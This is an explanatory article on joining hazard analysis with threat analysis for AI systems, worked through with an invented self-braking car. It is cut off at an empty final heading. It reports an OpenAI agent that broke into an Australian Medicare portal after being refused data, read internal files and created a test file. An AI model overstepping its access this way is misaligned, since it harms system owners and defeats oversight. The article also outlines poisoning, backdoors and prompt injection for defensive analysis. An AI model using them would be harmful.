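# Integrating security threat analysis with hazard analysis for AI

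## How an attacker changes a hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which designers work out how a system could injure people or do other damage, so that they can change the design before it does. Engineers developed its classic techniques for electromechanical systems, whose parts wear out and break. Threat analysis is the counterpart in security engineering, in which analysts consider who might want to cause damage or profit from it, and what those people could do. The two developed in separate professions with separate standards, and for a long time a team could do one without the other. Machine learning makes them harder to separate, because fog, for example, can expose a weakness in a model by chance, and someone who has studied the model can exploit the same weakness on purpose. Joint analysis means any procedure that treats accidental and deliberate causes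 of the same losses together.

### Basic terms and the braking example

A loss is an outcome the analysts want to prevent, such as injury, damage or disclosure of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, separates the two because designers control the system but not its surroundings. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant can prevent the hazard of a radioactive release, but they cannot control whether the wind carries the material towards a town.

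In security, a threat is a way someone could deliberately cause a loss, and a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use.

The braking example used from here on is an invented car that brakes by itself for pedestrians. A camera feeds images to a neural network, a separate radar watches the same road, and either can trigger the brakes. The network is a learned component, which means that engineers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules. The manufacturer sends new versions of the network over the air. The car has two hazards. H1 is failing to brake for a pedestrian, and H2 is braking hard for no reason. The figures are also invented. Each sensor misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, independently of the other. An attack occurs in one encounter in 10,000. Attacks on the camera succeed 30% of the time, and attacks on the radar succeed 20% of the time.

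*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. Like the system in the braking example, SMIRK uses a radar and a camera network, and its hazard workshop identified the same two hazards, "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking". But SMIRK's network examines the image only where the radar has already detected an object, so a miss by either sensor is enough to cause a missed pedestrian, whereas in the braking example both have to miss.

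### How carmakers rate hazards and threats

The car safety standard ISO 26262 sets out a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list possible malfunctions, combine them with driving situations, and rate each resulting hazardous event on three scales. *SafetyLens* (2020) defines severity as the extent of harm to people, exposure as the probability of being in the hazardous situation, and controllability as the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. The ratings determine the event's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D, with D requiring the most rigour. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the grading to a sum of the three ratings. Severity runs up to S3, exposure up to E4, and controllability up to C3, the hardest to control. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives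 B and 7 gives A; a lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL. A fatal event (S3) in an everyday situation (E4) that most drivers could avert (C1) therefore gets ASIL B, and the same event with a helpless driver (C3) gets ASIL D. H2 deserves as much attention as H1 because Borg and colleagues rated ghost braking slightly less severe than a missed pedestrian but far harder for the driver to control.

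Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the procedure in the car cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) illustrates it with a case very close to H2. The asset is the data traffic to the brakes, and the property to protect is its integrity. In the threat scenario, someone forges messages to the brake controller. The damage scenario is a collision after unintended full braking at high speed. Analysts rate the impact from negligible to severe under four headings (safety, financial, operational and privacy). They then trace the attack paths and rate the feasibility of each, meaning how easily someone could carry out the attack, from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, analysts use the rating of the most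 feasible one. TARA uses feasibility in place of the frequency of attacks because no one can estimate that frequency.

### The assumptions that intent breaks

In an invented example, two sensors each miss a pedestrian in one of every 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in a million. An attacker targets both sensors in one encounter in 10,000, and the two attacks succeed 30% and 20% of the time. If these successes are also independent, both attacks succeed in 6% of attempts, which adds six misses per million encounters. The total is about seven per million, and a reliability calculation that covers only chance failures omits six of them.

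Better sensors would barely reduce the total. If each sensor missed only once in 10,000 encounters, the chance term would fall a hundredfold, but the total would still be about six in a million. The main weakness of this calculation is that nobody can measure the attack rate in advance. If one encounter in 60,000 is attacked, attacks and chance contribute equally. If the rate is one in a million, attacks add only 0.06 in a million, and the calculation that ignores them is nearly right. A team that wants to leave attackers out of its analysis has to justify an attack rate about that low.

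The multiplication above assumes that **causes are independent**, which can be false even without an attacker. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, and in the incident they describe, the malfunction also cut power to the system that should have cleared the smoke. An attacker looks for such a shared cause. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) was the first study of physical attacks on a perception system that combines a camera with LiDAR, a laser range sensor. It did not determine whether adding radar would make the attack harder. If one object could defeat the camera every time it defeated the radar, the attacker in the braking example would succeed in 20% of attempts instead of 6%, and attacks would add 20 in a million.

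A car can also have two sensors and still depend mostly on one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, ran simulated attacks on five models that merge camera and radar data, disturbing one sensor at a time. Disturbing the camera badly degraded the merged result, because the models rely on its dense images, while disturbing the radar had much less effect. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, notes that a second sensor can defeat an attack, since an object missing from the LiDAR data may still show up in the camera. But researchers had tried only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in its table against combined sensors. A second sensor is therefore worth having, but the tests so far don't justify multiplying the two sensors' miss rates to estimate how often both would miss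 an object during an attack.

Past frequency helps predict future failures from corroding tanks and worn bearings, but attacks have no such stable rate, because knowledge of how to carry them out spreads. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) consider an electromagnetic pulse that upsets a car computer while it is verifying its own software. They allow the first attacker up to six months to develop the attack, and a follower with the published procedure and the same equipment up to a week. In the braking example, the rate of attacked encounters could be zero for years and then reach one in 1,000 after a single publication. Attacks would then add 60 in a million, even though the car had not changed.

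An attacker can seek out situations that are rare in normal use. HARA rates a hazardous event lower when the situation in which it occurs is rare, and at exposure E0 the event gets no ASIL. For example, low sun that dazzles the camera on one street for ten minutes a day affects a tiny share of a year's driving, but an attacker who picks the street and the hour is certain to encounter it. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reports this kind of planning in a wargame about a drone swarm that guards a military base. The attacking team listed striking while the drones' sensors were degraded and causing a collision with a building in bad weather.

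Many safeguards handle only one fault at a time because their designers assume that a second simultaneous fault is too improbable to matter. A parity bit, for example, reveals that one bit of data has flipped. Breier and Hou report that single-bit parity failed to protect a cipher against a laser, which typically flips several neighbouring bits at once. They also report that researchers have induced faults in lockstep chips certified to ASIL D, the highest grade. In a lockstep chip, two processor cores run the same program and compare results. Such a certificate is good evidence that a chip can handle random faults, but very little evidence that it can withstand deliberate ones.

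Unlike accidental causes, attackers adapt to defences. Breier and Hou describe a case in which a debug port, a connector left over from development, exposes a secret key. After the manufacturer closes the port, the easiest remaining way to get the key may be to measure the chip's power consumption, so the fix lowers the risk only to the level posed by the next easiest attack. The problem is worse for learned components. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that most defences for such components have worked in practice but are not proven, and that new attack techniques may defeat them. A fair test is therefore adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence.

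### Four kinds of cause

Reasonably foreseeable misuse and "feature abuse" both fall between an accident and an attack by a stranger, because the person responsible is entitled to use the car. Feature abuse means deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with systems that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. Its scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes feature abuse and cybersecurity threats. A new edition, at the working-draft stage as of July 2026, has the same exclusions.

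| Kind of cause | In the braking example | Where the car standards treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The radar breaks, or low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera in perfect order | ISO 26262 for the broken part, ISO 21448 for the sun |
| Foreseeable misuse by a careless user | The driver stops watching the road because the car brakes by itself | ISO 21448 |
| Malicious misuse by an authorised user | The owner or a mechanic loads an altered model | ISO/SAE 21434, if other people could suffer |
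| Attack by an outsider | A stranger forges an update or shows the camera a deceptive pattern | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness of a fault-free system into hazardous behaviour. Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448 and did not discuss attacks, so their safety case covers only the top two rows. This scope is legitimate, but a reader could easily take "safe" to cover the other rows too.

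Breier and Hou warn that analysts tend to forget the owner. An owner who disables a safety monitor can harm a pedestrian, but ISO/SAE 21434 rates harm to road users, and tampering with one's own car seems to affect no one else. Owners also have the best access, with unlimited time and the option of buying spare parts to practise on, while a workshop has hours or days and a thief or vandal has minutes to hours. The four kinds of cause also call for different evidence. Failure records provide a good deal of evidence about broken radars, and studies of drivers provide some about inattention, but neither helps with the mechanic or the stranger. After a crash, investigators may never find out which of the four caused it.

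### Attacks on the learned component

Some attacks exist only because a component learned its behaviour from data. Vassilev and colleagues define the main ones.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned component give a wrong output. It often looks ordinary to a person. One example would be a pattern printed on a jacket that stops the camera network from recognising the wearer, and this would lead towards H1.

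Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker needs to control only part of the data and doesn't need physical access to a car. For example, an attacker could make the model misbehave by labelling images of people with umbrellas as empty road before the manufacturer trains the next update.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a trigger the attacker has chosen is present, such as a particular sticker on a lamp post. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice something was wrong. Ordinary road tests are therefore unlikely to find the backdoor.

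Prompt injection means placing text in material a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the application combines its own trusted instructions and other people's text into one input. The braking example has no language model, but the drone swarm in Walsh and colleagues' wargame used one, and the attackers proposed planting such text in the physical surroundings for the drones to pick up.

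### What carries over unchanged

Adding attackers to the analysis doesn't require a new list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe a hazard as a state of the whole system, whatever the cause, and they list "brake failure" as a common mistake because it names a component. H1, "failing to brake for a pedestrian", applies whether the cause is dirt on the lens, a poisoned update or a patterned jacket. If it had been written as "the camera network misses a pedestrian", it would have excluded attacks on the radar or the brake commands.

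The wargame gives some support for this. Defenders and attackers listed the same four losses, though the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards also mostly matched, except that the defenders missed one, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. They differed more on the causes. Of the attackers' 21 attacks, the defenders had not anticipated 11, and 10 succeeded at least in part. This was one exercise on one system, so the proportions may not hold for other systems, but it suggests that a joint team should use its security expertise more to work out how hazards could come about than to identify them.

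Teams that already have a separate HARA and TARA can still cross-check them. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a cross-check in which safety experts compare the hazardous events in the HARA with the damage scenarios in the TARA to find anything missing from either list. The lists will not match completely. For instance, if someone steals the camera footage in the braking example, the privacy damage belongs in the TARA but not in the HARA.

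## Agreeing on scope, vocabulary and who does the work

A cross-check between a HARA and a TARA works only if both teams use the same words to mean the same things. Often they don't, and *TOMSAC* (Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one reason car safety and cybersecurity teams struggle to combine their results. The teams therefore start a joint analysis by agreeing on terminology, who does which part, and the system's boundaries.

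### Words that change meaning between professions

A safety engineer judges the risk of H1 by severity, exposure and controllability, while a security engineer judges it by impact and attack feasibility. In machine learning, "loss" is the size of a model's error on one example, and "risk" is the average of that error over all the data the model will receive. A researcher who reports that an update has lowered the loss means that the network's outputs are closer to the labels, which doesn't guarantee that fewer pedestrians will be hurt.

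"Safety" causes more trouble because it is also the name of a field. ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and *Co-engineering of Safety and Security Life Cycles for Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Bramberger, Martin and colleagues, 2019) notes that harm there means injury or damage to people's health. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces AI safety to worries in the mid-2000s about future machines more capable than people, and points out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also counts malicious use as a safety concern. A car safety engineer would pass a poisoned update to the security team, while many AI researchers would call it a safety problem.

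AI researchers use "robustness" both for coping with natural changes in the data and for resisting adversarial examples, so whether the camera counts as robust depends on who is speaking. In the invented figures, it detects 99.9% of pedestrians in ordinary encounters, which would satisfy many safety engineers, but 30% of attacks on it succeed.

The meaning of "incident" varies too. Safety engineers usually mean an injury or a near miss, and security engineers would include an intruder reading a single file. AI companies also use the word for a model acting against its developer's wishes. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents targeted a wiki, the company classed the event as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

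| Word | Safety engineer | Security engineer | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Severity of an accident, combined with exposure and controllability | Impact of an attack, combined with its feasibility | A model's average error, or any large danger from AI |
| Safety | No unreasonable risk of injury from malfunctions | One of several things an attack can damage, along with money, operations and privacy | Avoiding unintended harm, and for some authors misuse too |
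| Robustness | Working despite faults, noise and weather | Working despite deliberate interference | Either of these |
| Incident | An injury or near miss | A breach, even if it hurt nobody | A model behaving in a way its developer did not intend |

Adding a few words is usually enough to make a term clear, so the team doesn't have to decide which profession's usage is right. For example, it can write "robust to low sun" or "robust to printed patterns", and call the number that researchers minimise "training loss".

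### Dividing the field by intent

Lin and colleagues propose to end the confusion by using intent to separate AI safety from AI security. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty in its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the practical value of this with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise might garble the message, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob can recompute it to check that the two match. If an attacker might change the text and recompute the checksum, Alice needs a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key she shares with Bob. A car whose sensor messages carry only checksums is therefore protected against electrical noise but not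 against forged messages.

The proposal is harder to apply to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and ran inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and found that it could run commands on the server through the public web portal without logging in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

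Apparently no person intended the breach. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend", and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, says that the break-in "was unintended". If human intent decides whether a case belongs to AI safety or to security, this one belongs to AI safety. But the agent behaved as an intruder would, looking for a weakness after the portal had denied it information. Cybersecurity staff also dealt with the case at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

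The definition of AI security doesn't fit well either, because it concerns attacks on an AI system and here the AI system was the intruder. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and insiders as possible adversaries, all of them people. The four kinds of cause in the previous section also don't cover an outside agent with no malicious person behind it.

The defenders also could not have used intent to decide what to do. OpenAI reported the weakness on 10 September, but the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until a briefing twelve days later. By then Services Australia had confirmed the weakness and started fixing it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls for shared ways to handle AI cyber behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional". The Australian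 government is also linking the two fields. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents quickly. A government review also suggested a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

Knowing whether a problem was caused deliberately helps the team choose a defence, as the checksum shows, but it doesn't help much in deciding who should handle the problem. It makes more sense to assign each cause to the people with the skills to investigate it. The team should also treat any AI agent with access to the system as a possible intruder, even if nobody means harm.

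### Why the teams work apart

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues summarise a 2018 survey in which Huber and colleagues asked European automotive organisations how they combine safety and security. The organisations were generally aware that the two fields differ, but most did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other. Common problems were complexity, tracing requirements, managing changes and finding resources. The survey was exploratory. Practice may also have improved since then, because cybersecurity has become a condition of vehicle approval in many countries.

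In *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements*, Eames and Moffett (1999) studied the requirements of an air traffic control system. They found that safety and security specialists worked in isolation, although their requirements interacted, and used different system models and document structures. In the braking example, the safety team's diagram might show the camera, radar and brakes but not the update server, while the security team's diagram might show only the connection between the server and the car's network. Neither diagram would then show the whole path of an attack from the server to the brakes.

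Secrecy makes it harder for safety and security teams to work together. The consultancy Risktec observes in *Safe and Secure?* that safety work relies on open communication, whereas security staff share information on a need-to-know basis and some of their work requires clearance. A safety engineer may have to accept that an attack can defeat a safeguard but not be told how. Risktec also reports that the UK's nuclear regulator has integrated its safety and security organisations, while industry has moved slowly.

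Safety and security work also run on different schedules. Engineers carry out a HARA in the concept phase, before they design the details. Security risks can grow after the car is on sale, and Bramberger and colleagues note that ISO/SAE 21434 therefore requires manufacturers to monitor them until the car goes out of service. If the safety team has moved on to the next model, it may not be available to assess how a newly discovered attack affects H1.

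The Medicare case shows how much delay a poorly chosen contact can cause. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and it used an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. According to Information Age, the news reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email.

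### Separate, linked or unified

The arrangement that changes least keeps the two analyses separate and sets points at which the teams exchange results. In TOMSAC, the teams meet three times during the concept phase: at the start to agree on roles, responsibilities and regulations, after the risk assessments to compare their goals, and again after choosing requirements and protective measures. At the second meeting they fill in a grid of safety goals against security goals, marking an O where a security goal helps a safety goal and an X where it conflicts. Suppose one security goal in the braking example is to discard any sensor message that fails authentication. It gets an O against H2 because forged detections no longer reach the brakes. It gets an X against H1 because the car would also discard a genuine detection that noise had garbled. The teams need a separate procedure to resolve the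 conflicts that the grid exposes.

In a linked arrangement, the HARA and TARA remain separate but exchange findings while they are under way. Bramberger and colleagues run them in parallel and look for dependencies between them, so that the teams can find hazards that either would miss alone. The process produces an ASIL and a security risk level, which together determine the activities the project must carry out. It covers only security risks that affect safety, so a carmaker using it would still need a separate analysis for risks such as stolen camera footage.

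A unified analysis has one team, one model of the system and one procedure. Apvrille and Li, whose work Sabaliauskaite and colleagues review, assume that one person or team makes the initial design, and they check safety, security and performance in the same software tool. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues doubt that this carries over from smaller systems to whole vehicles. They also point out that the tool still examines the three properties separately, so it misses some of the ways they affect each other.

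Eames and Moffett concluded that unifying the risk analysis techniques of safety and security is inappropriate in most situations, and they preferred to harmonise them (quoted in Sabaliauskaite and colleagues). Specialists then need no retraining and can keep techniques that work.

Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević reply in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses* that the later a team finds an inconsistency, the more work it has to repeat. Their example is encryption, which can delay a message past the limit that safety allows. This is a strong argument against meeting late, but an early exchange point would catch the delay just as well as a unified analysis. Bramberger and colleagues also reply that a dangerous command can come from a hardware fault or an attack, and that studying only one of these causes leaves hazards undiscovered. This supports linking the analyses more than it supports merging them.

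Unifying the two analyses makes more sense for learned components, because retraining the camera network may fix errors caused by both low sun and a printed pattern. Two separate teams could each demand changes to the same network and undo each other's improvements. For the braking example, a reasonable compromise is one list of losses and hazards for the whole car, a single team for the network, and linked analyses by specialists for the radar and brakes. The drone wargame described earlier fits this arrangement, since defenders and attackers largely agreed on hazards but differed on causes.

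Researchers have proposed many methods for engineering safety and security together but offer little help in choosing between them. A 2020 survey by Kavallieratos and colleagues, which Sabaliauskaite and colleagues summarise, covers 68 methods. It classes 37 as integrated, meaning two separate but related processes, and 31 as unified. Relevant standards informed only 20, 45 were built for a single field of application, and 41 have no software support. The most serious gap is that 49 do not address how to resolve conflicts, so a team that adopts a published method will probably have to add that step itself. These counts describe proposed methods and do not show whether integrated or unified ones prevent more accidents. Kolb and colleagues separately compared 14 methods and found no large case studies.

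### A scope sheet for the braking example

Each profession normally begins with its own description of the system. Bramberger and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 starts from the system's functions, interfaces and environment, while SAE J3061, an older car cybersecurity guide, adds trust boundaries, the places where data arrives from a source that the system should not trust without checking. A shared scope sheet combines both descriptions so that the teams at least analyse the same car. The entries below are invented.

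| Item | Entry | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | L1: a pedestrian is killed or injured. L2: people in this car or a following car are killed or injured. L3: vehicles are damaged. L4: private camera footage is disclosed. | Both teams for L1 to L3, security for L4 |
| Hazards | H1: failing to brake for a pedestrian, which can lead to L1. H2: braking hard for nothing, which can lead to L2 and L3. | Safety |
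| Interfaces | Camera and radar links to the brake controller, over-the-air updates, the workshop's diagnostic port, the driver's pedals | Security, with safety checking the list |
| Data sources | Images from test cars, footage from customers' cars, labels from a contractor | Machine learning team |
| Suppliers | Makers of the camera, radar and brake controller, the labelling contractor, the company that hosts the update server | Purchasing, with a named contact at each supplier |
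| AI agents | Any agent that can change training data, code or updates | Security |

L4 has no hazard beside it because stolen footage does not make the car brake wrongly, but it stays on the sheet because a measure against H1 could affect it. For example, the machine learning team might want to store more footage of missed pedestrians.

The sheet also lists four exchange points. Before any analysis, the safety, security and machine learning teams agree on the sheet itself, the vocabulary, and who may see details of attacks. After the HARA and TARA, they compare hazards with threats and fill in the grid of goals. They meet again when they have chosen protective measures, and the machine learning team brings test results for bad weather and deliberate attacks. Finally, they meet before each new version of the network goes out to cars. Any team can call a meeting between these points if a supplier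 reports a fault or someone publishes a relevant attack.

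## Finding hazards from catalogues of attacks on AI

The scope sheet lists losses and hazards, but it doesn't show how an attacker could cause them. Few safety engineers follow research on attacks against neural networks, and many security engineers know mainly about intrusions into ordinary computers. Published catalogues of attacks on AI can fill some of this gap. The team goes through a catalogue entry by entry and asks whether an attacker could do the same to this car, and what the car would then do. The entries are only prompts, because they weren't written for a particular car.

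### What the catalogues contain

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, keeps a large catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. Its columns follow the steps of an attack. Each column, called a tactic, is one of the attacker's goals, such as getting access to a model, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that goal. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page from a security training site, gives totals of about 101 techniques and 57 case studies for the May 2026 version. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. The other two, which exist only in ATLAS, are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on.

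Two labels on each ATLAS technique help analysts choose which techniques to consider. One gives the type of system, which for the camera network in the braking example is "predictive AI". The other, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced, gives the technique's maturity. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means testers have made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" means real attackers have used it.

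The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, its main classes are evasion (using adversarial examples), poisoning, and privacy attacks. Generative systems have their own classes, including prompt injection. The latest edition, from 2025, also has an index of attacks and mitigations, so a team can look up a single attack.

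OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes two ranked lists of ten risks, one for applications built on language models and one for AI agents. Both lists group risks by type of weakness. "Excessive agency", for instance, means an application has more permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. The lists apply to the agents on the scope sheet that can change training data or code, but they are of little use for a camera network.

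STRIDE-AI starts from assets, such as the training data or the trained model. For each asset, analysts write down what it should do, how it could fail, and which security property the failure would violate. That property corresponds to one of the six threats in Microsoft's STRIDE scheme: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The method's worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Devices at the plants sign each measurement, which stops an attacker from inserting false ones. But the company adds the labels later, so the signatures don't stop anyone from switching them. Similarly, signing the footage from test cars would not protect the labels that a contractor adds to it.

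*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, lists 78 risks, most of them grouped under nine components of a generic system, from raw data in the world to the model's outputs. The list is especially useful for joint analysis because some of the risks involve no attacker. One is a feedback loop in which a model's output later becomes its own input. If the carmaker used the current camera network to label footage for the next version, pedestrians that the network missed would enter the training data as empty road, which would lead towards H1.

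### From a catalogue entry to a hazard

The team first chooses catalogue entries by the stage of the network's life and the access an attacker would have. In the braking example, the stages are collecting footage, labelling it, training, releasing an update and driving. For each stage, the team writes down who could interfere. Anyone on the street can put an object in front of the camera, for instance, but only the contractor's staff and a few employees can change labels. The team then discards any attack that needs access nobody could plausibly get.

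For each remaining entry, the team asks what wrong output it could cause. The camera network can make four main errors: it can miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there, put one in the wrong place, or report one too late. The team selects entries first because asking about all four errors for each of the about 101 techniques in ATLAS alone would mean some 400 questions.

Next, the team traces the wrong output through the rest of the car to see whether it leads to H1 or H2. If it leads to neither, the team records the entry and the reason. The table shows these steps for four entries, with invented details.

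| Entry | Stage and access | Wrong output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Driving; anyone who can place an object in the camera's view | Misses a person in a patterned jacket, or reports a person where there is only a printed pattern | H1 if the radar also misses the person; H2 with no other failure |
| Poisoning | Labelling; a worker at the contractor | The next version misses people with umbrellas | H1 if the radar also misses them, in every car that installs the update |
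| Tampered pretrained model | Before training; someone who can alter the file the carmaker downloads | Reports a pedestrian whenever a certain sticker is in view | H2 with no other failure, wherever the attacker puts the sticker |
| Theft of the model | After sale; an owner with time to experiment | None | Kept as preparation for evasion, so it contributes to H1 and H2 |

Tracing matters because the same kind of attack can contribute very differently to the two hazards. In the invented figures, a million encounters include 100 attacks. If all 100 target only the camera, 30 succeed, but a radar whose misses are independent of the camera's still detects nearly all of those pedestrians, which leaves 0.03 cases of H1. Fooling the camera alone can cause H2, because either sensor can trigger the brakes. If attacks that create a false pedestrian were as common and as successful, they would add 30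 cases of H2 per million encounters, a thousand times the number for H1. A team that thought of evasion only as a way to hide pedestrians would miss these more frequent cases.

A team that applies the procedure mechanically would mistakenly reject the theft entry, because stealing a model produces no wrong output. But MITRE describes how an attacker can query a model repeatedly, train a copy on the answers, design adversarial examples against the copy, and use them on the original. The attacker can also test an attack once and then use it on many devices that run the same model, so the owner of one car could prepare an attack on every car of that type. For each entry, the team should ask what wrong output it could cause and which other attack it would make easier.

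The tampered model reveals a different kind of omission. According to ATLAS, developers often download an open model and train it further on their own data. If the carmaker does this, the scope sheet should list the source of the download as a supplier, but the sheet in the previous section does not. The team can use the catalogue to correct its description of the system before tracing the attack to a hazard.

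The record of rejected entries is worth keeping because most reasons for rejection are assumptions about the design, and designs change.

| Rejected entry | Reason | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually misleading a model that learns during use | The network doesn't learn in the car | If it starts learning between updates |
| Running up the victim's computing bill | Detection runs in the car, with no charge per query | If detection moves to a remote server |
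| Prompt injection against the car | No language model in the car reads text | If one is added that can influence braking |

The last rejection covers only the car. If an AI agent helps to label footage, someone could plant text in a street scene that makes the agent mislabel it, and the camera network would then be trained on the wrong labels. The team therefore has to check the entry again for the labelling stage. Attacks that reconstruct training images from a model shouldn't be rejected either. They cause neither H1 nor H2, but they can lead directly to L4, the disclosure of private footage, so the security team takes them over.

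### Where catalogues mislead

The first difficulty is that catalogues sort attacks by method rather than by harm. ATLAS has an entry for external harms, divided into financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, harm to users and theft of intellectual property, but none of these descriptions mentions physical injury. A team that took its list of harms from ATLAS could therefore leave out injury to the pedestrian. The team can avoid this by taking losses and hazards from the scope sheet and sorting the finished table by hazard, which also makes it easy to see any hazard with no attacks listed.

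The maturity labels don't measure danger to a particular system either. MITRE labels evasion "realized", but the uses it describes are getting past malware detectors and biometric logins. It gives only a "demonstrated" label to interference through the physical environment, which is closer to the patterned jacket. The labels can also be too low. MITRE marks phishing with deepfakes "feasible", although the entry cites a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A team can use maturity to decide which entries to examine first, but it shouldn't discard the "feasible" ones.

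Catalogues also overlap, with each other and within themselves. Poisoning appears in ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy, the OWASP list for language models and the Berryville list, and STRIDE-AI would classify it as tampering with training data. Within ATLAS, the entries for extracting a model and for training a stand-in model by replication describe the same procedure in nearly the same words, because an attacker can use it for different purposes. The overlap is growing, as MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October (*Updates*, 2026). If the team counts each entry as a separate attack, poisoning will look several times as important as it is. The team can avoid this by using one catalogue as the main list and merging entries that need the same access and produce the same wrong output. Many ATLAS entries include the number of the matching ATT&CK entry, which makes some of the merging easy.

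Merging should not hide the steps that different attacks share. When MITRE (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, it mapped them to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the braking example, poisoned labels and a tampered pretrained model both reach the car through the release of a new version, so a check at that point could catch either, though it would not help against the jacket.

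A catalogue can only include an attack after someone has thought of it, and often only after someone has used it. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and about 101 in May 2026. Some of the additions may be old entries split up or reworded, but an analysis finished in September and not updated since would still have missed a lot. The NIST taxonomy changes more slowly. NIST planned to update it every year but has not replaced the March 2025 edition. The oldest of these lists, by McGraw and colleagues, does not include prompt injection in its top ten risks.

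Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and now publishes rapid reports on major incidents. This shortens the delay but also gives users more to keep up with. The team can record which version it used and, before each update of the camera network, examine only the entries that have changed since. It should also add a blank entry for each wrong output, to represent an attack that nobody has published. If the team considers a missed pedestrian unlikely only because it knows of no attack that causes one, the design depends on attackers knowing of no attacks outside the catalogue.

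Attacks in which the system does exactly what its designers wanted are the hardest to find this way. Suppose a robber steps in front of the car at night because it will always stop. The camera correctly detects a pedestrian and the car brakes as it should. No output is wrong, so the procedure has nothing to trace, and neither H1 nor H2 has occurred. Yet the people in the car may be hurt, which is L2. Some catalogue entries do cover the abuse of intended functions, particularly the tools that AI agents can use, but a general list cannot show how a robber would benefit from a stationary car. The team therefore needs to ask separately, for each function of the car, what someone could gain if it worked perfectly. For automatic braking, the answer might lead the team to add a hazard such as being unable to drive away from an attacker.

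### Starting from attacks or from losses

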